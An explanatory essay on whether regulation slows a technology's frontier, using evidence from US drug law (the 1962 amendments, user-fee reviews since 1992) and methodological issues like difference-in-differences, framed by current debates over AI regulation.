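# Can Regulation Slow a Technology's Frontier? Evidence from Drugs and Biotechnology, and What It Means for AI Forecasts

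## What it means to slow a frontier, and how it is measured

Companies spend time and money meeting rules meant to protect people from harm, and researchers have studied whether such regulation slows a field's frontier, meaning the most advanced capability or knowledge that exists anywhere, as distinct from what is on sale in one country. Medicines face some of the strictest rules. In most countries a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has judged evidence about it, a system called an approval regime. Carpenter (2024), a Harvard scholar of drug regulation, defines this kind of regulation as requiring a minimum of experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on them. A tightening of US drug law in 1962 gave economists their first famous test of how such rules affect innovation, and researchers have since studied medical devices, genetically modified crops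 and stem-cell research.

People disagree sharply about whether regulation slows a technology's frontier, lately because of artificial intelligence. In May 2026, after reports that President Trump was weighing a government veto over new AI models, Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a US advocacy group, cited medicines as a warning in the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026). He wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves about as many drugs as it did ten years ago, although companies are testing far more of them. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, had already rejected this kind of argument for AI. In his view, clear rules often speed up development, and any lead a country gains by dropping them lasts only months. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives a historical example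 of regulation slowing a technology. American regulation of nuclear power seems to have held back reactor research worldwide, and the essay treats a similar outcome for AI as plausible and quite bearable. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, reviewed studies of technology regulation and found support for neither the claim that rules consistently suppress innovation nor the claim that they consistently promote it.

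Some of the quarrel is about facts. A good part of it, though, comes from the word "slow", which covers several quite different events.

### How a drug reaches the market

Most of the evidence comes from drugs, which follow a long and fairly fixed route. The FDA's *The Drug Development Process* lists the stages as laboratory and animal tests, trials in people, the agency's review, and monitoring of the drug on the market. Before the first human trial, the company must send the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. The agency has 30 days to check them. It can impose a "clinical hold", which delays or stops the trial, but rarely does.

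Trials then run through three phases. The table shows how FDA's *Step 3* describes each phase and how long each step took between 2011 and 2020, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

| Step | What it is for | People in a trial | Length of one trial | Length of the whole step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Finding a tolerable dose and the acute side effects | 20 to 100 | Several months | 2.3 years |
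| Phase 2 | Early signs of benefit, more on side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 3.6 years |
| Phase 3 | Showing whether the drug benefits a specific group of patients | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 3.3 years |
| Application and review | The regulator's decision | None | None | 1.3 years |

The last two columns differ so much because a phase usually contains several trials, with pauses between them. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* (Demirci, Knicley and Fiorentino, 2024) found that a typical drug for a rare disease went through three phase 1 trials, four phase 2 trials and two phase 3 trials. By the FDA's rough figures, 70% of drugs get past phase 1, a third of those get past phase 2, and 25 to 30% of those get past phase 3, so only six or seven of every hundred drugs that start phase 1 get through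 all three phases.

The regulator controls the review directly, but review takes up only about an eighth of the ten and a half years. The FDA's median review time for 2012 to 2022 was 9.9 months, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. The regulator has more influence on development time, the years from the first tests in people to the application, because its standard of evidence determines how many trials a company must run and how big they have to be. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced a change to that standard. By default they would ask for one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, and they expected "a surge in drug development" to follow. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported the change along with former officials' worries about how the agency had gone about it.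 Worst Pills, Best Pills, a drug-safety publication, objected that the leaders had cited no evidence that a surge would follow.

Other delays have little to do with regulation. Patients take time to find, some diseases progress slowly, and companies hesitate between trials. *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026), by IQVIA, which runs trials and sells data about them, put the median length of clinical development at 10 years in 2025 and listed enrolment and the gaps between trials among the causes of delay. Regulation can still account for part of a gap, since a company may spend some of it getting the FDA's advice on its phase 3 design.

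### Four effects that go by one name

Suppose a government starts to require a longer phase 3 trial. Companies drop projects that are no longer profitable, so there are fewer products. Other projects still reach patients, but two years late. A company may instead move its research to a country with lighter rules (relocation), or switch to diseases where short trials are enough, which changes the direction of innovation without necessarily changing the amount.

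These outcomes have different consequences. A delay makes patients wait two more years for treatment but does not change the eventual number of drugs, although a study that stops counting drugs soon after the law will wrongly treat the late ones as lost. Relocation may do the world no harm if researchers work as well after the move. AI Impacts doubts that they do, because most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, such clusters are hard to build, and a cluster crushed by regulation typically does not reappear abroad. A change of direction is the hardest to judge, since a rule that steers companies away from useless drugs may be doing what the legislature wanted.

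A country can lose access to new drugs without any slowing of the worldwide frontier. In a hypothetical example, companies around the world develop 40 new drugs a year and sell them all in two countries, Norland and Sudland. Norland then requires an extra local trial. For 15 of the drugs, sales in Norland would not cover the cost of that trial, so the companies do not apply there. Norland's approvals fall from 40 to 25, and judged by that count alone, innovation appears to have dropped by more than a third. But the companies still develop 40 drugs, and all of them are available in Sudland.

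Now suppose Norland were a much bigger market. Without its sales, 6 of the 15 drugs would not be worth developing, so the world would get 34 drugs instead of 40, and the frontier would have slowed. But Norland's count is 25 in both versions, so nobody could tell from that count alone whether the frontier had slowed.

Drugs reach countries unevenly. *Regulatory approval assessments in the EU and comparator countries* (2026), from EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, tracked 258 new substances that the FDA had approved since 2021. The European Union's regulator had approved 159 of them, Japan's 107 and China's 73. Slow review is not always the reason. Of the six agencies covered in *Japan's PMDA had shortest review times for new drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2025), Japan's had the shortest median approval time in 2024, at 290 days against the FDA's 356. But companies applied there a median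 of 727 days after their first application anywhere.

### What the yardsticks miss

The most common measure is a count of new drugs, usually new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient has not been approved before. Whether a drug counts as new depends on which countries' earlier approvals are considered. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) counts 46 "novel" drugs for 2025, meaning new to the United States. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) counts 79 new substances that reached the market worldwide that year, 30 of them only in China.

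A count also gives a breakthrough and a near-copy the same weight. The FDA classed 20 of the 46 drugs it approved as first-in-class, meaning they work by a different mechanism from existing treatments. *A year in pharmacology* sorts drugs into three grades, from highest to lowest: the first drug ever approved for a condition, a drug with a new mechanism where other treatments exist, and another drug of a known type. Which grades are counted can change which country leads. Between 2020 and 2025 China approved 94 cancer drugs and the United States 87, according to RAPS's *Study: China outpaces the US in cancer approvals*, but the United States led by 30 to 6 on drugs that were the first of their class in the world.

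Annual approval counts are also noisy. The FDA approved 22 novel drugs in 2016 and 46 in 2017. Marchand's comparison with ten years ago therefore depends on the baseline year, because the 2025 total is about double the 2016 figure but the same as the 2017 one.

Development and review times look more solid, but they depend heavily on when measurement starts and stops. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) measured from the application to begin human trials to the application to sell, and found medians of 6.0 years for drugs in the FDA's faster programmes and 7.2 for the rest. ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank, gave a range of 11 to 16 years, measured from the first patent filing or first human subject to launch. Demirci and colleagues found 7.2 years for rare-disease drugs where an earlier study found 10.6, but they stopped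 at the application to sell, while the earlier study continued to approval. They also warn that their data may lack some of the first human trials. Development times exist only for drugs that finish, so a rule that causes the slowest projects to be abandoned will make the median look better.

Historians and economists like patents because they are plentiful and easy to search. But only a minority protect valuable inventions, according to *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025), a study of German patents. *Innovation Systems as Patent Networks* (2011) adds that industries differ in how readily they patent and that companies often prefer to keep a manufacturing process secret. Weighting patents or scientific papers by later citations gets closer to measuring importance, but *The Multidimensional Assessment of Scholarly Research Impact* (2014) lists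 missing references and inventors who file outside their home country among the problems. Papers and their citations track academic science fairly well but are a much weaker guide to work inside companies. Research spending, another common measure, can rise simply because compliance costs more, as Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen note.

Researchers usually measure relocation by where trials take place. IQVIA Institute counts a country once for every trial with at least one site there, so a country with one site in a trial counts as much as a country with two hundred. Companies also choose countries for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as the ease of recruiting patients, which *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* examines. Trial location does not measure where drugs were invented.

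### The missing comparison

Even a perfect measure of the frontier would record only what happened. To claim that a rule slowed the frontier, one also has to know what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe.

Comparing the years before a law with the years after it is a poor way to measure the law's effect. *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy*, citing Scannell and colleagues, reports about 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and 0.7 in the early 2000s. The decline was so steep that a fall followed almost any law passed in that period, whether or not the law contributed to it. Rules also seldom change alone, since the scandal that produces a law may frighten off investors too. And because a drug spends about ten years in development, the full effect of a rule that discourages new projects appears in approval counts only a decade later, when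 much else has changed.

The standard remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change over the same period in a similar unaffected group. Suppose a new rule covers heart drugs but not skin drugs, and yearly approvals are as follows.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart drugs (new rule) | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Skin drugs (no new rule) | 15 | 12 | −3 |

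Heart drugs fell by 8 after the new rule, from 20 to 12. Skin drugs fell by 3 with no new rule, so heart drugs would presumably have fallen by 3 anyway, to 17. The rule's estimated effect is therefore −8 − (−3) = −5, rather than the −8 given by a before-and-after comparison.

This comparison depends on the assumption that, without the rule, both groups would on average have changed by the same amount, which is called parallel trends. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) adds a condition of no anticipation, which fails if companies rush their heart drugs in before the rule starts and so inflate the "before" figure.

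The estimate depends on whether heart drugs would otherwise have fallen by the same amount as skin drugs or by the same percentage. Skin drugs fell by 20%. The same percentage fall would have taken heart drugs from 20 to 16, making the estimated loss 4. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the method, recommends justifying this choice, plotting the two groups over time, and reporting how much the estimate changes if the trends were not quite parallel. Parallel trends in earlier years are reassuring, but they cannot prove that the trends would have stayed parallel.

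Redirected research causes a different problem because it distorts the comparison group. Suppose both kinds of drug would have fallen by 5 without the rule, and companies responded to it by moving some of their heart researchers to skin drugs. Heart drugs end at 12 instead of 15, a loss of 3, and skin drugs end at 12 instead of 10, a gain of 2. The table is the same as before, so the method still gives a loss of 5, but patients have lost only one drug overall. The method can also underestimate the loss. If the longer heart trials take money from skin drugs, some of the damage occurs in the comparison group, and the subtraction removes it from the estimate.

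## The 1962 US drug amendments

Before 1962, an American company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but usually not that it worked. Under a 1938 law, the company submitted an application and could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency intervened. The FDA sometimes asked for proof of effectiveness, for instance for a cancer drug when a working treatment already existed. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, officials reasoned that an ineffective drug was unsafe for such patients. In October 1962, Congress ended this arrangement with amendments named after Senator Estes Kefauver and Representative Oren Harris. Far fewer new drugs appeared in the following years, and economists have debated ever since how much of the decline the law caused.

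### What the law changed

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962) require the FDA to refuse any drug without "substantial evidence" that it does what its label claims. The act defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts. For many companies, this meant running controlled trials for the first time.

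The act also gave the FDA control over trials in people. The agency could demand animal results before the first human test. It could also make each investigator promise to supervise the patients personally and not to pass the drug to anyone else. Doctors had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent, unless the doctors judged this not feasible or against the patient's interests.

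Under the amendments, a drug application no longer took effect automatically if the FDA failed to act. The agency had 180 days, or longer if the company agreed, to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. Reviews soon took far longer than 180 days. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) estimate that the average wait rose from 7 months before 1962 to 27 months from 1967 on, though they acknowledge that their data are crude.

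### Why Congress passed it

Kefauver's Senate hearings opened in 1959 with a focus on prices, examining drug patents and how much companies charged compared with what they spent on research. His bill found too little support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases. Meanwhile, companies were selling thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, in more than 40 countries. By the autumn of 1961, foreign health officials had linked it to severe limb defects in newborns, and thousands of cases emerged worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve the American version because there was too little evidence on long-term toxicity. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress passed a rewritten bill without most of the price provisions.

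The 1962 act's rules on trials addressed the thalidomide scandal more directly than its requirement for proof of efficacy. The American licensee had given the unapproved drug to nearly 20,000 patients, some of them pregnant, and the FDA later identified 17 cases of birth defects in the country. Companies could at that time send an experimental drug freely to any qualified investigator, as long as the label described it as experimental, and the 1962 act ended that practice. Critics argue that the law fits the scandal badly. Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, note that thalidomide worked well as a sedative and that the 1938 law already allowed the FDA to reject unsafe drugs. This criticism applies to the efficacy requirement but not to the rules on trials.

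The timing makes the law's effect hard to isolate, because the scandal alone could have made companies and doctors more careful. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that the number of new drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

### Peltzman's forecast

American and foreign companies introduced 233 new chemical entities in the United States in 1957–61, 93 in 1962–66 and 76 in 1967–71. This decline is undisputed. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how many they would have introduced without the amendments.

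Peltzman assumed that companies launch more new drugs, after some delay, when the market for drugs grows. He measured the market by the number of prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors' services. He estimated the relationship from 1948 to 1962, then used it to predict the number of new drugs in later years from their market figures. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, reports that this predicted 41 new chemical entities a year, against an actual 16. Peltzman attributed the whole gap of 25 drugs a year, about 60% of the predicted number, to the amendments.

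This gap need not be a loss, since Congress wanted useless drugs to disappear. Peltzman therefore looked for signs that buyers had often wasted money on new drugs before 1962. If they had, sales of those drugs should have fallen as doctors and patients learned the truth, and drugs launched under the new law should have held their sales better, but they did not. He also used ratings of drugs by hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association. According to Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976), these ratings suggested that at most about 10% of new drugs before 1962 were ineffective, and that the share was roughly the same afterwards. Peltzman likened the law to "an arbitrary marketing quota" on new drugs.

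Peltzman weighed the money consumers saved by not buying ineffective drugs against the value of the good drugs they never got. He estimated a net loss comparable to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases. Presidents' economic advisers cited his work in their 1975, 1987 and 1989 reports. Hooper and Henderson suggest that patients today may have about 60% fewer good new drugs than they would have had without the amendments. But Peltzman's estimate covers only the first years after the law, so it cannot show that the gap has lasted for six decades.

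Even for those first years, the forecast has an obvious weakness because it depends only on demand. If companies had been running out of ideas, or had become more cautious after thalidomide, the equation would still have predicted 41 drugs a year, and Peltzman would still have blamed the law for the shortfall. He did make one check that avoids this problem, which found that the number of new drugs in America fell by 54% relative to the number in Britain.

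### Baily and the supply of ideas

Martin Baily had taken a different route in 1972. He looked at how many new drugs American companies discovered and launched per dollar of research, and allowed two things to reduce that number: the law, and a shrinking stock of discoveries left to make. His equation, fitted to the years 1954 to 1969, was

log(N/E) = 4.71 − 1.34 × D − 0.039 × P

N is the number of new drugs in a year, and E is inflation-adjusted research spending about five years earlier. D is 0 up to 1961 and 1 from 1962 on, so it captures any lasting change at that date. P is the average number of drugs introduced over an earlier seven-year period, included on the theory that every drug found leaves one fewer to find. Because the equation is in logarithms, the −1.34 means that the law cut the number of new drugs per dollar of research by a factor of about 3.8, even after allowing for the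 depletion of opportunities.

When Grabowski and colleagues refitted the equation with the years up to 1974, the effect of depletion nearly vanished and the coefficient on the law grew from −1.34 to −2.26. Taken literally, the new coefficient would mean that the law had made new drugs almost ten times as expensive, compared with about four times in the earlier estimate. An estimate that changes this much when five years are added is a poor guide to the law's effect. Because the data cover one country and the law changed only once, in 1962, the equation cannot separate the law's effect from that of anything else that changed permanently at about the same time.

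### Britain as the control

Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which had the same science and went through the same scandal but did not pass the same law. Until 1963 British companies only had to register a new drug. That year the government set up a committee to review safety before sale, roughly what the United States had required since 1938. Britain did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. If companies everywhere were running out of discoveries, or safety testing was becoming more elaborate, British research should have suffered too.

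The comparison is a form of difference-in-differences. For each country, the economists counted the new drugs discovered in its own laboratories and launched there, then divided that number by research spending about five years earlier.

| New drugs per million dollars of research (1963 dollars) | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
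| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell by a factor of 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If all causes other than the US law reduced productivity by the same factor in both countries, the law accounts for a factor of 5.9 ÷ 2.8, or about 2.1. By this estimate, the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, and other causes raised it somewhat more, by a factor of 2.8.

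Britain's decline was smaller than the United States' in proportional terms but larger in drugs per million dollars, 0.264 against 0.193, so subtracting one absolute decline from the other would make the US law look helpful. Proportions are the better measure because they don't depend on the exchange rate used to convert pounds to dollars. More expensive testing would also tend to multiply the cost of each drug, rather than reduce the number of drugs per million dollars by the same amount in every country.

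The study's main estimates come from a regression that follows the same logic. British productivity fell by about 15% a year from 1960 to 1970. The economists assumed that American productivity would have fallen at that rate without the law, and measured how much further it dropped. The extra drop corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise in the cost of a new drug. When they measured regulation by the FDA's average approval time instead of by whether the law was in force, the rise was 1.9-fold. Allowing for longer delays between research and launch lowered the two figures to 2.2 and 1.8. They concluded that the law raised costs by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase.

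This is the best of the early studies, but it has little data from before the law. The British figures begin in 1960, too late to check whether the two countries had been moving in parallel, and two years is a short baseline for such a volatile series. The variable for the law also switches on in 1962, although Congress acted only in October of that year, so the law's estimated effect includes some of the fall that came before it.

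The study also measures the amendments' effect on the cost of each drug, which is only part of their effect on the number of drugs. If research becomes less profitable, companies will eventually do less of it. Grabowski and colleagues cite David Schwartzman's estimate that the pre-tax return on drug research fell from 22.8% in the early 1960s to 6.6% for drugs launched in 1966–72. They took this as a hint that cuts in research spending were still to come.

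British productivity fell by 58% between 1966–70 and 1970–74, while American productivity fell by only 26%. The larger British fall may reflect Britain's own drug law of 1971, but companies had begun work on most of the drugs launched in 1970–74 before that law took effect.

Comparing kinds of drug within one country avoids some of the difficulties of comparing countries. Steven Wiggins did this in 1981 with American data from the 1970s, and he too found that regulation reduced the number of new drugs.

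### Which companies were hurt, and what moved abroad

The burden fell unevenly across companies. Grabowski and Vernon (1977), in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, counted 51 companies that launched at least one new chemical entity in the United States in 1957–61, and 23 in 1967–71. Between those periods, the four largest companies' share of innovation, measured by the early sales of new drugs, rose from 24% to 49%, although their share of all drug sales stayed at about 26%.

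Some of this reflects the number of drugs, since 76 drugs cannot come from as many companies as 233 drugs can. The doubling of the largest companies' share is harder to explain this way, but it appeared only in the last five years, when a few best-sellers could have swung the figure. In 1990, Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the rules had badly damaged research productivity at small companies. Large companies' productivity fell much less, and their sales rose because their smaller rivals were weaker.

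Large companies could also launch drugs and run early tests abroad. Grabowski and Vernon traced American-discovered drugs that were launched in Britain. Of the 57 launched in 1960–62, 38 had already gone on sale in the United States, and only 6 arrived there later or not at all. Of the 28 launched in 1972–74, only 8 had already gone on sale in the United States, and 18 arrived there later or had still not arrived. Fifteen large American firms ran nearly all their first human tests at home before 1966, but by 1974 they ran about half of them abroad.

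Laboratories moved abroad more slowly. American companies spent about 15% of their research money abroad in 1974, although that share had doubled in a few years. Much of the shift therefore delayed medicines for American patients rather than reducing the number developed worldwide. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, called this delay the "drug lag". He compared the drugs available in the United States and Britain and concluded that Britain had gained effective medicines sooner, with little added harm from side effects.

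### Objections that the British comparison can meet

Critics of Peltzman's conclusion could point out that drug research was already becoming less productive before 1962. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that American productivity fell by about 10% a year between 1954 and 1960, though the estimate is imprecise. This weakens any simple comparison of the years before and after the law. It is less of a problem for the comparison with Britain, which allows for a continuing decline and looks for an extra drop on top of it. Estimated without the British figures, the American decline after 1960 was about 9% a year, much the same as before, so the earlier trend alone cannot explain the sudden fall.

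Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, argued that medicine had reached a plateau and had to wait for new science, noting that the number of new drugs had also fallen in England, France and West Germany. Part of that decline, however, may have resulted from the American law. US companies had between 38 and 47% of British drug sales, so a drug they dropped because of the FDA was also missing from the British count. The number of American discoveries launched in Britain fell from 57 in 1960–62 to 24 in 1966–68. Grabowski and colleagues therefore counted only drugs that each country's own laboratories had discovered.

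With that adjustment, British productivity still fell almost threefold, so Schmidt was right that something other than the US law was at work. A worldwide shortage of ideas could explain why the United States did twice as badly only if American laboratories had specialised in fields that ran out of ideas sooner. Testing that would have required data on research spending for each class of drug, which companies did not publish.

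The same reasoning answers much of Lebergott's point about fear after thalidomide. The drug had directly harmed British families, so British doctors and companies had at least as much reason as American ones to become cautious.

Britain was also not a clean control, because it tightened its own rules in 1963. Grabowski and colleagues tested for a break in British productivity at that date and estimated a drop of about 30%. With only eleven years of data, the drop was not statistically significant, but the test does not rule out a real effect. If the British rules did reduce productivity, the method wrongly counts that reduction as part of the ordinary decline and understates the American law's effect. The influence of US rules on British laboratories biases the estimate in the same direction, so the estimated doubling of costs may be too low.

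### Were the missing drugs any good?

The comparison with Britain does not show whether the missing drugs were worth having. Britain did not require proof of efficacy until 1971, so companies could sell ineffective drugs there. Even if the US law had blocked only ineffective drugs, American productivity would have fallen behind Britain's, and the method would have counted the gap as a loss.

Peltzman estimated that at most one drug in ten had been ineffective. A review ordered by Congress in the 1962 law led to a much higher figure. Panels of experts examined about 3,400 formulations of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, and judged only 12% to be effective for everything their makers claimed. After further trials and court cases, the FDA concluded that about a third of the drugs approved in that period were ineffective.

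The two figures measure different things. The review covered every kind of new product, including combinations and new dosage forms of old drugs, whereas Peltzman counted only new chemical entities. His experts also judged by general medical opinion, while the review panels looked for evidence that the companies had submitted. If the higher figure did apply to Peltzman's drugs, a third of his predicted 41 a year would have been useless and about 27 would have worked. Even if all 16 drugs that appeared each year worked, about 11 good drugs a year were missing. Applying his own figure of 10% both before and after the law gives a loss of about 22 good drugs a year. So weeding out bad drugs could account for at most about 14 of the 25 missing drugs, provided that his forecast of 41 was right.

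The FDA's better argument was that important drugs had continued to appear. Between 1971 and 1974 its officials drew up four lists of important new drugs, and Grabowski set out their yearly counts side by side. The averages of those counts for the years before and after the law are as follows.

| List drawn up in | Important drugs a year, 1957–61 | Important drugs a year, 1963–70 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
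| 1971 | 15.2 | 9.1 | −40% |
| 1972 | 6.4 | 4.9 | −24% |
| 1973 | 7.4 | 5.9 | −21% |
| 1974 | 4.4 | 4.3 | −3% |

Introductions of new chemical entities fell by about 64% between 1957–61 and 1962–71. On every list, important drugs fell by a smaller percentage. But the lists differ widely. For 1959, one includes 21 important drugs and another includes 4. The FDA was also judging the effects of its own work. According to Grabowski and colleagues, most lists by academics show a clear decline in important drugs.

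Sales data are also evidence against the FDA's position. New drugs' share of the market fell from 20% in 1957–61 to 5.5% in 1967–71, roughly in proportion to the fall in their number. If companies had dropped only trivial drugs, the remaining ones should have sold more on average. But sales are an imperfect measure of medical value, because doctors do not always prescribe the best drug and an important treatment for a rare disease may sell little. The law most likely deprived patients of some valuable drugs, but fewer than the drop in the number of new drugs suggests.

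### Testing may create buyers

All these studies treat testing as a cost to companies. Daniel Carpenter has argued that it also changes what buyers are willing to use. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, model the idea as a game between a company and a regulator. Neither knows how good a product is, and only experiments can improve their estimates.

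Suppose two of the five results so far are good, so the product's estimated success rate is 40%. A company that profits from any sale would launch it straight away. The regulator requires at least 42%, so the company has to run another trial. A good result makes the record three out of six, or 50%, and the regulator approves. A bad result makes it two out of six, or 33%, and the company must try again or give up. The regulator's standard is only slightly higher than the company's, but the difference is enough to cause a trial that would not otherwise have happened.

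Test results reduce buyers' uncertainty about the products they choose among. In Carpenter and colleagues' model, people therefore use more of the products and switch more readily to better ones, even if testing barely raises average quality. Earlier cost-benefit studies leave out this gain.

The FDA describes a "heightened sense of confidence" in medicines after 1962, and Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that Kelsey's stand on thalidomide was "the most vivid event" in building the agency's reputation. There is less hard evidence that this confidence led people to use more drugs. The figures in Grabowski and colleagues imply that the average new drug took about 0.09% of the market in 1957–61 and 0.07% in 1967–71, so doctors did not take up new drugs more eagerly after the law. Total drug sales more than doubled in dollar terms between 1961 and 1971. Confidence may have contributed, but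 so may rising incomes and prices. The British comparison doesn't address this question, because it measures how many drugs a research dollar produces, not how much people use them.

### Mulligan and the cost of waiting

Peltzman had to guess the value of drugs that never existed. In 2021, Mulligan revisited the problem using two cases in which the benefits are easier to see.

Mulligan's first case was generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. Doctors already know whether these medicines work, so slow approval does little to protect patients from useless ones. After the FDA began prioritizing competition in 2017, generic approvals rose from 54 a month to 73, and drug prices fell relative to other prices. Mulligan estimates that patients gained more from the competition than society lost through weaker incentives to invent. Barriers to copies protect inventors'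 profits, so looser rules for generics can discourage the development of new drugs.

Mulligan's other case was the COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna settled the genetic sequence for its vaccine on 13 January 2020 and made its first batch for trials by 7 February. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Mulligan calculated in two ways what a six-month delay in such a vaccine would cost the United States.

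The simpler method counts only deaths. He assumed 500,000 COVID deaths a year, a vaccine that prevents 90% of them, and a value of $2.1 million per life, which he reduced from the usual figure of about $10 million because most victims were old or ill. A half-year delay then costs 0.5 × 500,000 × 0.9 × $2.1 million, or about $0.47 trillion.

This leaves out what people gave up to avoid infection, such as work, schooling and ordinary medical appointments. Mulligan had earlier estimated that a full shutdown of non-essential activity costs $4.3 trillion per half-year and cuts private production by 25.4%. If a vaccine would have raised production by 5%, a six-month delay costs 5/25.4 of the $4.3 trillion, or $0.85 trillion. If the vaccine would also have halved deaths, the delay costs another $0.26 trillion, for a total of $1.11 trillion. Other assumptions give totals from $0.68 trillion to $2.05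 trillion.

These sums show how expensive a delay can be when a disease is shutting down the economy, a case that no estimate based on the 1960s would include. They do not show that regulation caused a six-month delay in 2020. Mulligan assumed that length for convenience and invites readers to scale the result up or down. Companies also needed time to build factories and to find out whether the vaccines worked, which they would have wanted to know under any rules. The sums do not account for people who might have refused a less-tested vaccine. Mulligan acknowledges that a hasty approval could damage the FDA's reputation, and leaves the size of that risk to future research.

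## Faster drug reviews in the United States since 1992

Thirty years after the 1962 amendments, American patients were still waiting longer for many drugs than patients abroad. Between 1980 and 1992 only 8% of new drugs went on sale first in the United States, and people with AIDS waited for medicines already available in other countries. The FDA had too few reviewers and could not afford computers for all of them. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay part of the cost of reviewing their applications. The FDA officially kept the same standard of evidence, so the act comes close to a test of faster review alone.

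### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Companies at first paid a fee for each application and an annual fee for each factory and each product. The application fee for 2006 was $767,400, according to the FDA's 2005 white paper *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*. Companies paid no fee for about a quarter of applications, for instance because the drug treated a rare disease. Congress let the FDA collect the fees only if ordinary public funding stayed above a minimum, so that the fees would add to taxpayers' money instead of replacing it. The drug review staff grew from 1,277 in 1992 to 2,503 in 2004.

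In return, the FDA agreed to decide on 90% of applications for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, within six months, and on 90% of other applications within 12 months. After 1997 the 12 months became 10. The act lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, so the FDA would risk losing the money that pays its reviewers if it kept missing its deadlines.

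The FDA can meet its deadline by refusing a drug or asking for more data. The company's reply then starts another round of review, so approval often takes longer than the deadline. Even so, the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 22.1 months in 1993 to 13.8 in 2003, and for priority drugs from 13.2 months to 6.4. The share of applications approved in the first round showed no clear trend, which the FDA cites as evidence that it did not lower its standard.

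### How much of the fall the act explains

Ernst Berndt and his co-authors estimated in 2005 that the act had cut review times by 5 to 6% a year. In 2008 Tomas Philipson, working with Berndt and others, estimated cuts of 6 to 7% a year under the original act and 3 to 4% a year under its 1997 renewal. *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, 2019) reports both estimates. Cuts of 6.5% a year for five years and 3.5% a year for the next five would reduce review times by about 40% in total. Between 1993 and 2003, the median review time fell by 38% for standard drugs and 52% for priority drugs. If the 2008 estimates are right, the act accounts for almost all of the improvement for standard drugs and most of it for priority drugs.

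Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) credited faster reviews to extra staff rather than to the 1992 user-fee act itself. They studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 extra staff. The amount of money mattered much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers. They calculated that approval would still have taken around 24 months if staffing had stayed at its 1980 level. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003), Carpenter said the benefit of extra staff was visible several years before the act, and the team had found no further effect of the act itself.

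Dismissing the role of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 in faster reviews goes too far, since its fees paid for many of the extra reviewers. The disagreement is mainly about what would have happened without the fees. If Congress would have hired the same people with tax money, the act deserves little credit. That is doubtful, because the FDA's budget figures show that public funding for drug review grew far more slowly than total funding for it.

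The estimate of 3.3 months saved per 100 added staff cannot hold for the whole increase. Drug-review staff grew by 1,226 between 1992 and 2004, which at that rate would have cut 40 months from reviews that took about 22 months. The first extra reviewers must have helped much more than the last. Management also matters. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, compared the FDA's review divisions between 2004 and 2012 and found that the fastest, which handled cancer and antiviral drugs, approved drugs three times as fast as the slowest, without more resources or simpler work.

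### Whether companies did more research

A faster review brings sales forward and leaves more time to sell the drug before its patent expires. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that the act had raised producers' gains by $11 to 13 billion. Their 2008 version lowered that estimate to $7 to 11 billion and put the gain to consumers at $7 to 20 billion. Both estimates include only the value of getting existing drugs sooner. If higher profits also led companies to develop more drugs, the benefit would be larger.

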